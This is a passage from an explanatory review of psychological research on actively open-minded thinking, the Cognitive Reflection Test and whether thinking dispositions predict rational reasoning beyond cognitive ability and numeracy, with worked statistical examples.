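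The other four games were upsets, in which the facts generally pointed to the wrong team. People who had requested more facts did much worse on these games (−.50), and people with high AOT scores did no better than others. Gathering evidence can still be sensible, since nobody can know in advance which games will be upsets. Haran and colleagues analyzed the two groups of games separately, so it is unclear how much AOT helped across all ten.

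### Forecasting world events

A forecasting tournament provided a longer and more realistic test. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 volunteers who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. The questions came from a US intelligence research agency and included whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. Forecasters gave probabilities and could update them until the question closed.

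Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs, the score is

$$(1 - 0.75)^2 + (0 - 0.25)^2 = 0.125.$$

Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. The average was 0.30, while someone who always gave every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53. Because people chose their own questions, Mellers and colleagues compared each forecaster with others who answered the same ones.

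A seven-item AOT scale correlated −.10 with these adjusted scores, so more open-minded people were slightly more accurate. Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles that measure cognitive ability, correlated −.23 with the scores, and tests of political knowledge correlated about −.2. Mellers and colleagues also assigned forecasters at random to work in teams or not, and working in a team correlated −.30. If accuracy and AOT scores follow bell curves, a forecaster above the median in AOT had about a 53% chance of being more accurate than the median forecaster.

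The questionnaire was short and rather unreliable (.65), but correcting for measurement error only raises the correlation to about .13 in absolute value. The choice of participants may have weakened the correlation more. All participants had university degrees and had volunteered for a demanding hobby. Their average AOT score was 5.9 out of 7, and nobody scored below 4. By their own account, almost none of them were closed-minded, so the sample cannot show how badly closed-minded people would forecast. The relation may well be stronger in the general population, but these data are not evidence that AOT has a major influence on forecasting.

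### The decoupling account

AOT scales do better at predicting performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks. The 30-item version correlated with all 20 tests in Stanovich and Toplak's battery, and it usually improved prediction beyond cognitive ability alone. They attribute this to cognitive decoupling, which means keeping an imagined situation separate from one's view of the real one.

Ben knows the rule about conjunctions but gets the Linda problem wrong. To get it right, he first has to hold back the answer that comes to mind because Linda sounds like a feminist, and then find a better one. He can find one by imagining all the bank tellers who match her description and picking out the feminists among them, which means ignoring how well the description fits a feminist. This can be surprisingly hard. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould knew the right answer, but felt as if a little creature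 in his head kept jumping up and down and shouting that Linda couldn't just be a bank teller.

According to Stanovich and Toplak, keeping such an imagined situation in mind takes ability, but starting to imagine it depends on disposition. They think AOT items measure this disposition. Someone who rejects the idea that quick decisions are wise should be more willing to hold back a first answer, and someone who thinks people should revise their conclusions should be more used to setting a view aside and asking what would follow if it were wrong. People who have practiced probability until the right answer comes to mind first don't need to decouple.

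Stanovich and Toplak present the decoupling account as a conjecture based on the content of the items and the pattern of correlations. Haran and colleagues' results suggest a simpler mechanism, in which high scorers gather more information before they answer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Linda problem already includes all the information needed to solve it. But decoupling does not explain the results with colored balls, because that task has no tempting wrong answer to suppress. Both mechanisms may therefore be real and matter for different tasks. A more serious difficulty for the decoupling account is that AOT scales do not predict who avoids myside bias, even though avoiding it requires people to detach from their own views.

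### Endorsing a norm and following it

An obvious objection to AOT questionnaires is that they measure what people think of open-mindedness, not whether they practice it. Of the 13 items in the 2023 scale, 11 are about what people should do or what good thinking is like. Only two are about the respondent, and one of these begins "I like to think that", so Carla could get a high score by answering honestly.

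Researchers largely accept this description. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, a guide to a short form of the scale, describes the scale as assessing beliefs about whether such thinking is good. Pennycook and colleagues treat their own version as a measure of a "meta-belief", a belief about how beliefs should change. Baron selected items for his short form with this in mind. He argues that people's beliefs about good thinking influence how they think, so measuring those beliefs should provide some information about their thinking habits.

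The studies by Haran and colleagues partly support him. People who endorsed the norm looked more often and asked for more facts without being told to. But the correlation was about .25, which is weak enough that many people could be like Carla. If both measures follow bell curves, 42% of those above the median in AOT looked less often than the median person.

The gap could be wider where everyone has learned that open-mindedness is the approved answer. Emlen Metz developed AOT tests for American schoolchildren aged about 12 and 13, and most scored near the maximum, at both poor public schools and expensive private ones. Some questions required them to argue for a view they rejected, such as that women should not be allowed to vote, and most could do it. Baron suspects that schools have taught children to respect people who disagree with them. He doubts that this lesson carries over to private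 decisions, such as those about health, or that it teaches children how confident to be.

Researchers can avoid questionnaires by scoring what people say or write. On one such measure, integrative complexity, people score higher when they acknowledge more than one view of an issue and relate the views to each other. Baron regards acknowledging more than one view as essentially the same as fairness in AOT. Most studies of integrative complexity use specialized material such as legislators' speeches, which show how politicians argue in public but not necessarily how they make up their minds. For disputed issues, Stanovich and Toplak recommend testing people more directly by finding out what they believe, presenting evidence against it, and seeing what they do with that evidence.

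## Cognitive reflection and whether it is more than mathematical ability

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) scores people's answers to problems rather than their opinions about good thinking, so it avoids the main weakness of open-mindedness questionnaires. It is designed to measure cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an answer that comes to mind immediately and override it if necessary. In the best known of its three original problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

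Most people think of 10 cents. But a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so

$$b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10.$$

This gives 2*b* = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

The other two problems also have an intuitive answer that is wrong. In one version, 2 nurses take 2 minutes to measure the blood pressure of 2 patients, and the question is how long 200 nurses would need for 200 patients. The answer is 2 minutes, not 200. In another, tea doubles in strength every hour and is ready after six hours, so it reaches half its final strength after five hours, not three.

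*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test as a measure of one type of cognitive ability, then described that type as an "ability or disposition" to reflect on a question and resist the first response. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether the test measures an ability or a disposition.

### Reading a disposition into a wrong answer

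Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, argued that the test captures a disposition. They found that it predicted performance on a wide range of heuristics-and-biases tasks better than measures of cognitive ability, thinking dispositions or executive functioning (mental control, such as holding back a habitual response). It still added substantially to the prediction after they controlled for all of those measures.

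Their explanation is that people are cognitive misers, who avoid mental effort when they can. The bat-and-ball problem looks so easy that a cognitive miser will answer 10 cents without checking. Intelligence tests don't measure this tendency in the same way, and questionnaires depend on people knowing how much they avoid effort. Toplak and colleagues point out that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, though they could presumably have solved the equation.

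Still, an answer of 10 cents is a mistake in mathematics, and it takes an argument to turn it into evidence of a disposition. The argument has five premises:

1. The wrong answer comes to mind first for nearly everyone.
2. People who give it know enough mathematics to find the right one.
3. They would have noticed the error if they had checked.
4. People who answer correctly thought of the wrong answer and rejected it.
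5. People treat other questions much as they treat these puzzles.

Ana may answer 10 cents because she lacks the knowledge to set up the equation, in which case her answer isn't evidence that she is careless. Similarly, if Ben answers 5 cents because he has seen the puzzle before or immediately thinks of the right method, his answer isn't evidence that he is reflective.

### The case for mathematics

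If the CRT predicts good reasoning mainly because it measures mathematical knowledge, ordinary mathematics problems with no tempting wrong answer should predict it just as well. Baron and colleagues tested this in 2015 by changing the numbers in CRT problems so that no answer came to mind at once but the problems stayed about as hard. *The false allure of fast lures* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2020) reports that the altered problems correlated with endorsement of AOT and with logical reasoning about as strongly as the originals did.

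Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, used the kinds of errors people make to estimate reflection and numerical ability separately from the same test. Someone who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem has fallen for the tempting answer, while someone who answers 7 cents has apparently resisted it but got the sum wrong. Numerical ability accounted for the test's power to predict sound decisions, patience, willingness to take risks and self-reported financial outcomes, and reflection added no further predictive power.

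Attali and Bar-Hillel compared the two kinds of problem by giving 252 online workers six CRT-style problems and 18 ordinary ones from a graduate admissions test. Six of the ordinary problems also had a tempting wrong answer. For example, a square with a perimeter of 25 has sides of 6.25, but some people quickly answer 5. The workers also did reasoning and choice tasks, including the reasoning problems that Toplak and colleagues had used.

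To find out whether two tests measure the same thing, researchers have to allow for measurement error, which makes the tests look less alike than they are. The simplest correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx} \, r_{yy}}}.$$

In Attali and Bar-Hillel's second study, 1,286 people preparing for the admissions test answered six CRT problems and 20 mathematics problems without tempting wrong answers. The two scores correlated .66 and had reliabilities of .64 and .81, so the correlation corrected for measurement error is .66/.72, or .92. The correlation between latent variables, which represent what several imperfect measures have in common, was also about .92 in this study and .90 in the first.

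Tempting answers did not improve prediction either. A problem predicted reasoning better if it was a good mathematics item, meaning that people who solved it tended to solve the others too. It made no difference whether a single wrong answer dominated the errors. In the first study, five CRT problems correlated .52 with the reasoning and choice tasks, and so did five mathematics problems without tempting answers. (This comparison slightly favors mathematics, because Attali and Bar-Hillel picked the best five of twelve.)

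Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, found much the same among 506 students in Zagreb. Their ten-item CRT had a latent correlation of .93 with the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four probability questions without tempting wrong answers, such as how often a five-sided die would show an odd number in 50 throws. A model with a single trait behind both tests fit the data as well as a model with two. Half of the students also did five kinds of heuristics-and-biases task. The numeracy test predicted performance on three kinds better than the CRT did, and the CRT predicted one better.

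Erceg and colleagues also used four invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like the one about roses. These have a tempting answer but need no mathematics. Students who resisted the tempting answer also tended to consider base rates (how common something is) when they judged probabilities, with a latent correlation of .33. The correlation fell to .01 after the researchers removed the effect of numeracy.

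The largest body of evidence is *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2022), a meta-analysis whose individual comparisons cover between 624 and 20,307 people. Intelligence and numerical ability together explained 69% of the variance in cognitive reflection. Otero and her coauthors found no separate reflection factor, and the results were similar for verbal versions of the test. A disposition might account for some of the remaining 31%, but unexplained variance is not evidence of one.

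In an earlier paper by the same team, *Criterion Validity of Cognitive Reflection for Predicting Job Performance and Training Proficiency* (2021), adding the CRT to intelligence raised the correlation with job performance from .440 to .465. The correlation with success in education and training rose only from .620 to .622. The team took the first increase as evidence that reflection and intelligence are distinct, but this evidence is weak because they did not control for numerical ability.

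These results suggest that the CRT and mathematics tests measure nearly the same thing, but not what that thing is. Erceg and colleagues think that part of it is a disposition to be careful from the start, since taking more time can improve answers on both kinds of test. Baron makes a similar point about patience and Raven's matrices. Attali and Bar-Hillel were unsure whether the CRT predicts so well because of mathematical ability, general intelligence or a reflective style. They were confident only that its predictive power did not depend on the tempting answers.

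### The adversarial collaboration

Attali and Bar-Hillel then joined Frederick, Andrew Meyer and Daniel Kahneman in an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers who disagree design together. They recruited 4,407 people from four online platforms for *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024). Participants first attempted eight CRT problems, then eight graduate admissions test problems that were comparably difficult but had no strongly tempting wrong answer.

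Some of the CRT problems fit the theory better than others. In one, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Only 26% of participants correctly answered that the hammer costs $15, and 67% answered $30. In another, Jack can drink a bottle of cider in 6 days and Jill can drink one in 12. Together they drink 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4 of a bottle a day, so a bottle lasts them 4 days. On this problem, 31% answered correctly and 19% gave the tempting answer, 9. The other half made some other mistake, which looks more like trouble with mathematics than a failure to check.

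Meyer and colleagues compared how well the two tests predicted four outcomes:

- Numeracy, measured with eight arithmetic items.
- Beliefs, where people scored higher for accepting evolution and for rejecting religion, the paranormal and meaningless but impressive-sounding sentences.
- Preferences, measured with nine choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, or between sure amounts and gambles.
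- Non-mathematical reflection, measured with eight problems that have tempting wrong answers but need little or no mathematics.

Scores on the CRT and the mathematics test correlated .75, and the latent correlation was .88. If both latent variables follow bell curves, about 84% of the people in the top half on one are also in the top half on the other. Even so, a two-factor model fit the answers better than a one-factor model.

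The table gives standardized regression coefficients for the two tests when both predict the same outcome. The first number in each cell is for the mathematics test and the second is for the CRT. "Corrected" means that Meyer and colleagues estimated what a test without measurement error would show.

| Outcome | Neither corrected | Mathematics corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | .51 / .22 | .67 / .06 | .62 / .12 |
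| Beliefs | .17 / .29 | .21 / .24 | .04 / .42 |
| Preferences | .09 / .23 | .11 / .21 | −.05 / .37 |
| Non-mathematical reflection | .12 / .46 | .17 / .42 | −.09 / .67 |

The CRT was the better predictor of everything except numeracy, which the mathematics test predicted better, though the CRT's lead in predicting beliefs was small (.24 against .21). The middle column is the most convincing because it puts the CRT at a disadvantage. The CRT added something there even to an error-free mathematics test, whereas a second test often seems to add something only because the first measures ability imperfectly.

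The preferences are a less useful outcome because their scoring is partly based on the CRT. Wanting money now is not an error in itself, so Meyer and colleagues gave a point for each option that high CRT scorers had favored in earlier research. A high preference score is therefore not the same as rational performance.

Meyer and colleagues next used the non-mathematical problems to explain the CRT's predictive success. After correction, these problems and the mathematics test each correlated .88 with the CRT. Together, the two sets of problems accounted for everything the CRT predicted. Only mathematics significantly predicted numeracy, and only non-mathematical reflection significantly predicted beliefs and preferences.

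This is good evidence that the CRT measures something besides mathematical ability, and slightly weaker evidence that it measures reflection. The CRT and the non-mathematical problems both consist of trick questions, so people who have learned to distrust trick questions would do well on both. But it is hard to see why skill with trick questions alone would make someone more likely to accept evolution or doubt the paranormal.

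Attali and Bar-Hillel thus endorsed the conclusion that the CRT is not just a mathematics test, although the latent correlation was hardly lower than in their own earlier studies. The new study had a much larger sample and measured different outcomes. Many of the reasoning tasks in their earlier studies involved probability and statistics, which require much the same abilities as mathematics. They had already suggested that an outcome such as religious skepticism might distinguish the CRT from a mathematics test.

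### A second chance

Near the end of the study, participants unexpectedly learned which problems they had missed, saw their wrong answers again, and had a chance to correct them. People who are told that $30 is wrong no longer have to check it themselves, so scores after correction should depend less on willingness to check and more on mathematical ability. These scores should therefore predict an outcome better than the original scores do if the CRT predicts it because of mathematical ability, and worse if the CRT predicts it because of reflection.

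The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. Meyer and colleagues then entered both scores into the same regressions, with these coefficients:

| Outcome | Original CRT score | Score after the second chance |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | .11 | .55 |
| Mathematics test | .33 | .47 |
| Beliefs | .21 | .23 |
| Preferences | .28 | .02 |
| Non-mathematical reflection | .48 | .08 |

The second chance made the CRT a better predictor of numeracy and mathematics and a much worse predictor of preferences and non-mathematical reflection, as the reflection account predicts. Overall, it did not change how well the CRT predicted beliefs, although the effect varied between items. This exception is awkward for that account because beliefs are the outcome closest to epistemic rationality.

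The rise in scores is also smaller than one might expect from the reflection account. People missed 5.3 problems on average and corrected only 1.2 of them (23%) after learning their answers were wrong. Some may not have made the effort by the end of a long online survey. Still, it seems unlikely that most wrong answers came from people who could easily have found the right one. A low CRT score is therefore weak evidence about any one person's disposition, even if the scores of thousands of people provide some information about reflection.

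Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest claims depend heavily on correcting for unreliability. The corrected figures estimate what infinitely long tests would show, but the reflection scale has only eight items. The claim that reflection fully explains the CRT's advantage depends on this correction, though the advantage itself also appears in the uncorrected scores.

### Right answers that come first

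The reflection account also assumes that people who answer correctly first thought of the wrong answer and then rejected it. Researchers can check this by asking people to think aloud. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study that did this with the mathematical CRT. In 77% of the correct responses, people had started with the correct answer. In 39% of the responses that gave the tempting wrong answer, people had reflected on it and kept it.

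Byrd and colleagues describe another experiment in which people answered once under time pressure or mental load, and again after deliberation. Of those who were right the second time, 67% had already been right the first time.

Byrd and colleagues ran two think-aloud studies, with 201 people in total, on a verbal version of the CRT. One item asks what place you are in after you pass the runner in second place. The correct answer is second, but the tempting answer is first. They counted a response as reflective if the person reconsidered an answer or voiced a reason for or against one, though raters agreed only moderately on which responses were reflective. Most correct responses involved reflection and most tempting wrong ones did not, with exceptions in 19 to 31% of cases. The verbal test therefore fits the standard interpretation better than the mathematical one does.

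But people can reflect without overriding a first answer. After each item, Byrd and colleagues asked whether the tempting answer had crossed the person's mind. People who had considered more of the tempting answers almost always gave more of them. Those who thought of "first place" seem not to have rejected it often, and many of those who answered correctly may have reasoned carefully without ever thinking of the tempting answer. This fits Erceg and colleagues' idea of being careful from the start.

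In an experiment that Attali and Bar-Hillel describe, researchers tracked the cursor while people chose between answers on a screen. The cursor tended to drift toward the tempting answer first, even when people went on to choose the correct one. This suggests that the tempting answer attracts even people who answer correctly, though perhaps often too briefly for them to notice or report.

Memory is another source of quick correct answers. When Attali and Bar-Hillel gave the three original problems to online workers, typical response times were as short as 7 seconds, and correct answers came faster than tempting wrong ones. Familiarity also affected how difficult the newer versions were. Students preparing for the admissions test found all 18 ordinary mathematics problems easier than online workers did, but the workers solved 62% of the CRT problems and the students only 52%. In Byrd and colleagues'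 studies, people who mentioned having seen some of the items before scored about one standard deviation higher. Other researchers have found that repeated exposure does little to weaken the CRT's correlations with other measures, so the test can still serve as a short measure of ability, even though people who remember an answer can give it without reflecting.

### Choices without a tempting answer

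If the CRT measured only the tendency to override tempting answers, high scorers should have no advantage on tasks without them. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, studied 249 people who each made 250 choices between two stocks. Each time, they saw whether four experts expected each stock to do well and how often each expert was right.

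Suppose an expert who is right 80 times in 100 favors stock A, two who are right 60 times in 100 favor stock B, and a fourth has no preference. The first expert gives odds of 80 to 20, or 4, for A. The other two each give odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, for B, and together 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A is therefore the better choice, although more experts favor B. Statisticians call this method naive Bayes, and Glöckner and Jekel counted a choice as rational if it agreed with the method.

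People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) made more rational choices (r = .32), but CRT scores correlated .62 with intelligence. With intelligence, age and sex held constant, the CRT's coefficient was only .14 and just missed statistical significance (p = .063). People who took longer to choose made more rational choices (.40), so taking time seems to have helped, but high CRT scorers did not take longer (−.03), nor were they more confident (.03).

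Glöckner and Jekel also tested whether high and low scorers used different methods. People could follow the most reliable expert and ignore the rest, or give every expert an equal vote. They could also weigh all the information at once and settle on the most coherent picture of it, as the parallel constraint satisfaction model proposes. This model fit the choices best at every level of the CRT. It matched 84% of choices among people who scored 0, though there were only seven of them, and 91% among those who scored 7. High scorers therefore seem to have used the same method as everyone else, but more consistently.

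These comparisons of methods were exploratory, and Glöckner and Jekel did not measure numeracy. The task consists of combining percentages, so numerical skill could explain some of the advantage that remained after they controlled for intelligence. CRT scores were unrelated to how prudent people rated themselves (.05), although prudence is defined in the questionnaire as deliberating carefully and holding back impulses.

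## Whether disposition measures predict rational performance beyond ability

A measure has incremental validity if it improves a prediction beyond what other measures achieve. In research on thinking dispositions, the outcome is usually a score on heuristics-and-biases tasks, and the other measures are tests of cognitive ability. People with higher cognitive ability also tend to score higher on disposition questionnaires. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to actively open-minded thinking?*, found a correlation of .43 between IQ and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) among 670 people. An AOT scale could therefore predict good reasoning only because people with higher ability score higher on it.

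To check this, researchers often calculate a partial correlation, which is roughly the correlation between two measures among people who are equal on a third. If *Y* is performance, *D* the disposition score and *A* the ability score, it is

$$r_{YD \cdot A} = \frac{r_{YD} - r_{YA}\, r_{DA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{YA}^2)(1 - r_{DA}^2)}}.$$

The product in the numerator is the correlation *Y* and *D* would have if ability were the only thing connecting them. The formula subtracts this product from their observed correlation and rescales the result.

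Klaczynski (2014), in *Heuristics and biases*, gave 216 undergraduates 16 problems about probability and statistics that had tempting wrong answers. Scores correlated .36 with a disposition questionnaire and .38 with ability, and the questionnaire and ability correlated .19. If ability fully explained the link between the questionnaire and performance, they would correlate only .38 × .19 = .07. Controlling for ability lowers the correlation only slightly, from .36 to .32.

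### From a partial correlation to a disposition

Suppose Ben and his classmate Dora have the same score on an ability test. Dora scores higher on an AOT scale and gets the Linda problem right, while Ben gets it wrong. If researchers find many pairs like this, they may conclude that the disposition contributes to performance beyond ability. That conclusion needs four further premises.

To conclude that Dora's disposition made her reason better than Ben, we must assume that the ability score captures all the ability the task requires. Dora may be more able than Ben but have slept badly before the test, or she may be better at probability, which the test didn't cover. We must also assume that the AOT scale measures her disposition and not her knowledge of which answers sound thoughtful, and that nothing else raised both her AOT score and her reasoning score. A good statistics course could have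 raised both by teaching her the conjunction rule and praising people who change their minds. Finally, we must assume that the disposition improved her reasoning. She may instead have come to value careful thought because she was already good at it.

### Results from questionnaires

Stanovich and West tested their AOT scale on argument evaluation when they introduced it in 1997. Students judged the quality of arguments about real-life situations, and to do well they had to set aside their own opinions. Stanovich and Toplak describe the association between AOT scores and performance as moderate and report that it remained after controlling for cognitive ability.

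*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a 2008 study by West, Toplak and Stanovich, a composite of disposition measures explained 3% of the variance in rational performance beyond scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Three percent is the square of .17, so the addition was real but small.

The broadest evidence comes from the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which Stanovich, West and Toplak published in 2016. Its 20 subtests cover skills as different as probabilistic reasoning and avoiding overconfidence. According to Stanovich and Toplak, the 30-item AOT scale correlated with all 20 and explained variance beyond cognitive ability in 17 of them. Some of the simple correlations were large. AOT correlated −.44 with superstitious thinking among university students and −.59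 in an online sample. Its correlations with belief in conspiracy theories ranged from −.26 to −.48.

The count of 17 is evidence of breadth but doesn't show how much AOT added, because even half a percent of variance can be statistically significant in a large sample. The control for ability may also have been narrow. Burgoyne and colleagues describe the ability test used with the battery as limited, consisting of antonyms, a word checklist and analogies. If the same test served as the control, it measured little of the numerical ability that probability problems require.

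*Open-minded and reflective thinking predicts reasoning and meta-reasoning* (2023) used stricter controls. It compared AOT with cognitive reflection on a ratio-bias task, in which people might, for example, choose between a lottery with 9 winning tickets in 100 and one with 1 in 10. The second gives a better chance of winning, but the first can seem better because it has more winning tickets. With numeracy, cognitive ability and relevant knowledge held constant, AOT predicted accuracy better than reflection did. It also better predicted how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

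The comparison with reflection is a little unfair, because tests of cognitive reflection overlap so heavily with mathematics tests that controlling for numeracy removes much of what they measure. An AOT questionnaire contains no arithmetic, so the same control removes less of what it measures. Still, its ability to predict performance on a numerical task with numeracy held constant is useful evidence, because numeracy is the most obvious rival explanation.

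Klaczynski also measured numeracy. The correlations he published imply that dispositions explained about 6% of the variance in performance beyond ability and numeracy together. Besides AOT, his questionnaire covered need for cognition, trust in intuition and impulsive decisions. He included another 16 problems in which the tempting answer was correct. Students solved about 90% of these, compared with 34 to 49% of the problems in each set where the tempting answer was wrong. None of the three measures (dispositions, ability and numeracy) predicted who got the easier problems right. This is consistent with dispositions mattering mainly when a first answer needs checking, but scores that high also leave little variation to predict.

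Need for cognition also has some support from a study of how people reach their answers. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) tested 41 people and then another 133 on arguments such as "Mice are bigger than dogs, dogs are bigger than elephants, so mice are bigger than elephants." The argument is valid, although its conclusion is absurd. They analyzed the answers with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. When told to judge by logic, people high in need for cognition were better at resolving the conflict between logic and belief. But because people were told how to judge, the task measures something closer to maximal than to typical performance.

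### How much intelligence leaves unexplained

Intelligence correlates only modestly with single reasoning tasks, and Stanovich and West maintain that the correlation stays well below perfect even after correcting for unreliable tests and for samples with a narrow range of ability. Burgoyne and colleagues measured the relationship with latent variables, which largely remove measurement error. Their data came from 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and the rest of Atlanta. About half had attended college. Over several two-hour sessions, participants took ten tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and control of attention, along with four reasoning tasks.

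Three of the reasoning tasks had enough in common to define a rationality factor. One consisted of seven conjunction problems like Linda's. In another, a personal description pointed to one group and the base rates to another. The third was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. (If the rule is that every card with an A has an even number on the back, they should turn over the A and the 7, but many choose the A and the 4.)

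The rationality factor correlated .54 with general intelligence, so the two shared 29% of their variance. A model that treated them as the same thing fit the data significantly worse. Removing what the three tasks shared with the ability tests still left the tasks with something in common.

Measurement error is therefore unlikely to explain most of the other 71%, so dispositions could explain some of it. But Burgoyne and colleagues did not measure dispositions, so their data cannot show that they do. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including learned rules, differences in how people monitor their confidence, and the similar format of the reasoning questions. Learned rules are a strong candidate because the factor mostly reflected the conjunction problems, which had a loading of .86 (1 would be a perfect match). Without the relevant rule, Ana could miss all seven of these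 problems however carefully she thought about them.

The gap also looks smaller with a broader set of tasks. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of .695 between total scores on the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking and the short verbal ability test. That leaves about half of the variance unexplained, some of which must be measurement error.

### The measurement-error objection

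Controlling for scores on an ability test does not fully control for ability. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which both rise with temperature. In a simulation of 120 days, the two correlated .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to .33. The ratings were a noisy measure of temperature, so ice cream sales still carried extra information about temperature.

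An ability test can be noisy in the same way. Suppose that true ability correlates .6 with performance and .4 with a disposition scale, and that the scale has no effect of its own. (The .4 is realistic, given the correlation of .43 between IQ and AOT.) Performance and the scale then correlate .6 × .4 = .24, entirely because of ability. Now suppose that the ability test has a reliability of .7, which means that 70% of the variance in its scores reflects true differences. Its correlations shrink by a factor of √.7, or about .84, to .50 with performance and .33 with the scale. The partial correlation is

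$$\frac{.24 - (.50 \times .33)}{\sqrt{(1 - .50^2)(1 - .33^2)}} \approx .09.$$

If a disposition scale predicts nothing beyond ability, its partial correlation with rational performance, controlling for ability, should be zero. But the ability test removed only 70% of the correlation that ability produced, and the rest looks like a contribution from the scale. With 1,000 people, a partial correlation of .09 is statistically significant (p ≈ .005).

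Larger samples make the problem worse because they make small correlations easier to detect, including those created by measurement error. In this example, about 24% of studies with 200 people would find a significant contribution that doesn't exist, as would about 80% of studies with 1,000, although the intended error rate is 5%. Westfall and Yarkoni find that false results are usually most common when reliability is between .3 and .7. Below that range, the measures are so noisy that researchers seldom find anything.

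The objection applies to the 17 subtests that AOT predicted beyond ability. If 20 subtests all resembled the task in the example, a study of 1,000 people would show false contributions on about 16 of them. If true ability correlated only .3 with each subtest, the expected number would fall to about five. Reasoning tasks vary in how strongly they correlate with ability, so measurement error could explain a fair number of the 17, though probably not all.

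The size of a contribution is more informative than its significance. In the example, the scale seems to explain an additional 0.6% of the variance. The same underlying correlations would produce the 3% in the 2008 study only if the ability test's reliability were about .3, far below that of the SAT. Measurement error also cannot explain the correlation of −.59 between AOT and superstition. If AOT correlates about .5 with true ability, ability alone could produce that figure only if it correlated −1.18 with superstition, which is impossible because correlations cannot go below −1.

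### Latent variables as a remedy

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend that researchers use latent variables in place of test scores. With several tests of ability, a statistical model can estimate how much error each contains and allow for it. With only one score, researchers can assume a range of reliabilities and see whether their conclusion holds throughout. If the ability score has reliability *r<sub>AA</sub>*, the corrected partial correlation is

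$$\frac{r_{AA}\, r_{YD} - r_{YA}\, r_{DA}}{\sqrt{(r_{AA} - r_{YA}^2)(r_{AA} - r_{DA}^2)}}.$$

This correction gives zero for the invented scale, as it should, and changes little for Klaczynski's data. His two ability tests correlated .47, which implies a reliability of about .64 for their combined score, and the correction lowers the partial correlation from .32 to .29. Even with a reliability of .5, it would be .27. Dispositions and ability were only weakly correlated in his sample, so controlling for a better ability test would have lowered the partial correlation only slightly.

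Some contributions remain even when latent variables are used. Westfall and Yarkoni reanalyzed data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' measures of the same trait, such as extraversion, often seemed to make separate contributions to predicting behavior. With latent variables, these separate contributions almost disappeared. But honesty-humility, which only one questionnaire measured, still predicted some behaviors beyond the other questionnaire's five traits.

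*Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences in Heuristics* (Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to testing a disposition than two other studies that correct for measurement error. Burgoyne and colleagues' study has no disposition measure, and the adversarial collaboration on the CRT compares reflection with mathematics. Jackson and colleagues gave 250 psychology students in Sydney three reasoning tests to estimate their latent ability, and asked how confident they were in each answer. They also used mock medical and financial decisions to estimate how confident each student had to be before acting, for example before treating a patient instead of ordering a blood test. They expected students with low confidence and high thresholds for acting to check their first answers more.

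With ability and thresholds held constant, less confident students did better on three of the four reasoning tasks that had correct answers. It seems to have helped students to be less sure of themselves than their ability would justify. Without these controls, confidence ratings correlated positively with CRT scores (.23 to .30), because more able students were also more confident. Higher thresholds clearly helped only on the CRT.

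Jackson and colleagues observed these tendencies during tasks rather than relying on students' beliefs about their own thinking. But the result needs replication because it depends on separating confidence from ability, two latent variables that correlated .62. A general tendency toward low confidence also differs from AOT, which requires confidence to match the evidence.

### Reasoning tasks with little in common

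People who do well on one reasoning task often do no better than others on the next, although the phrase "rational performance" suggests a single quality. Jackson and colleagues began with seven tasks and dropped two because their reliabilities were .39 and .43. Correlations among the four remaining tasks with correct answers ranged from zero to .43. For example, resistance to framing was unrelated to scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (.01).

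Burgoyne and colleagues had a stranger result on their fourth reasoning task, in which people estimated probabilities from a base rate and a test result, as in the virus problem. People who did better on the other tasks gave less accurate answers on this one. The researchers understandably excluded it from the rationality factor because it would have made the factor hard to interpret, but the remaining three tasks make rationality look more unified than the original four did.

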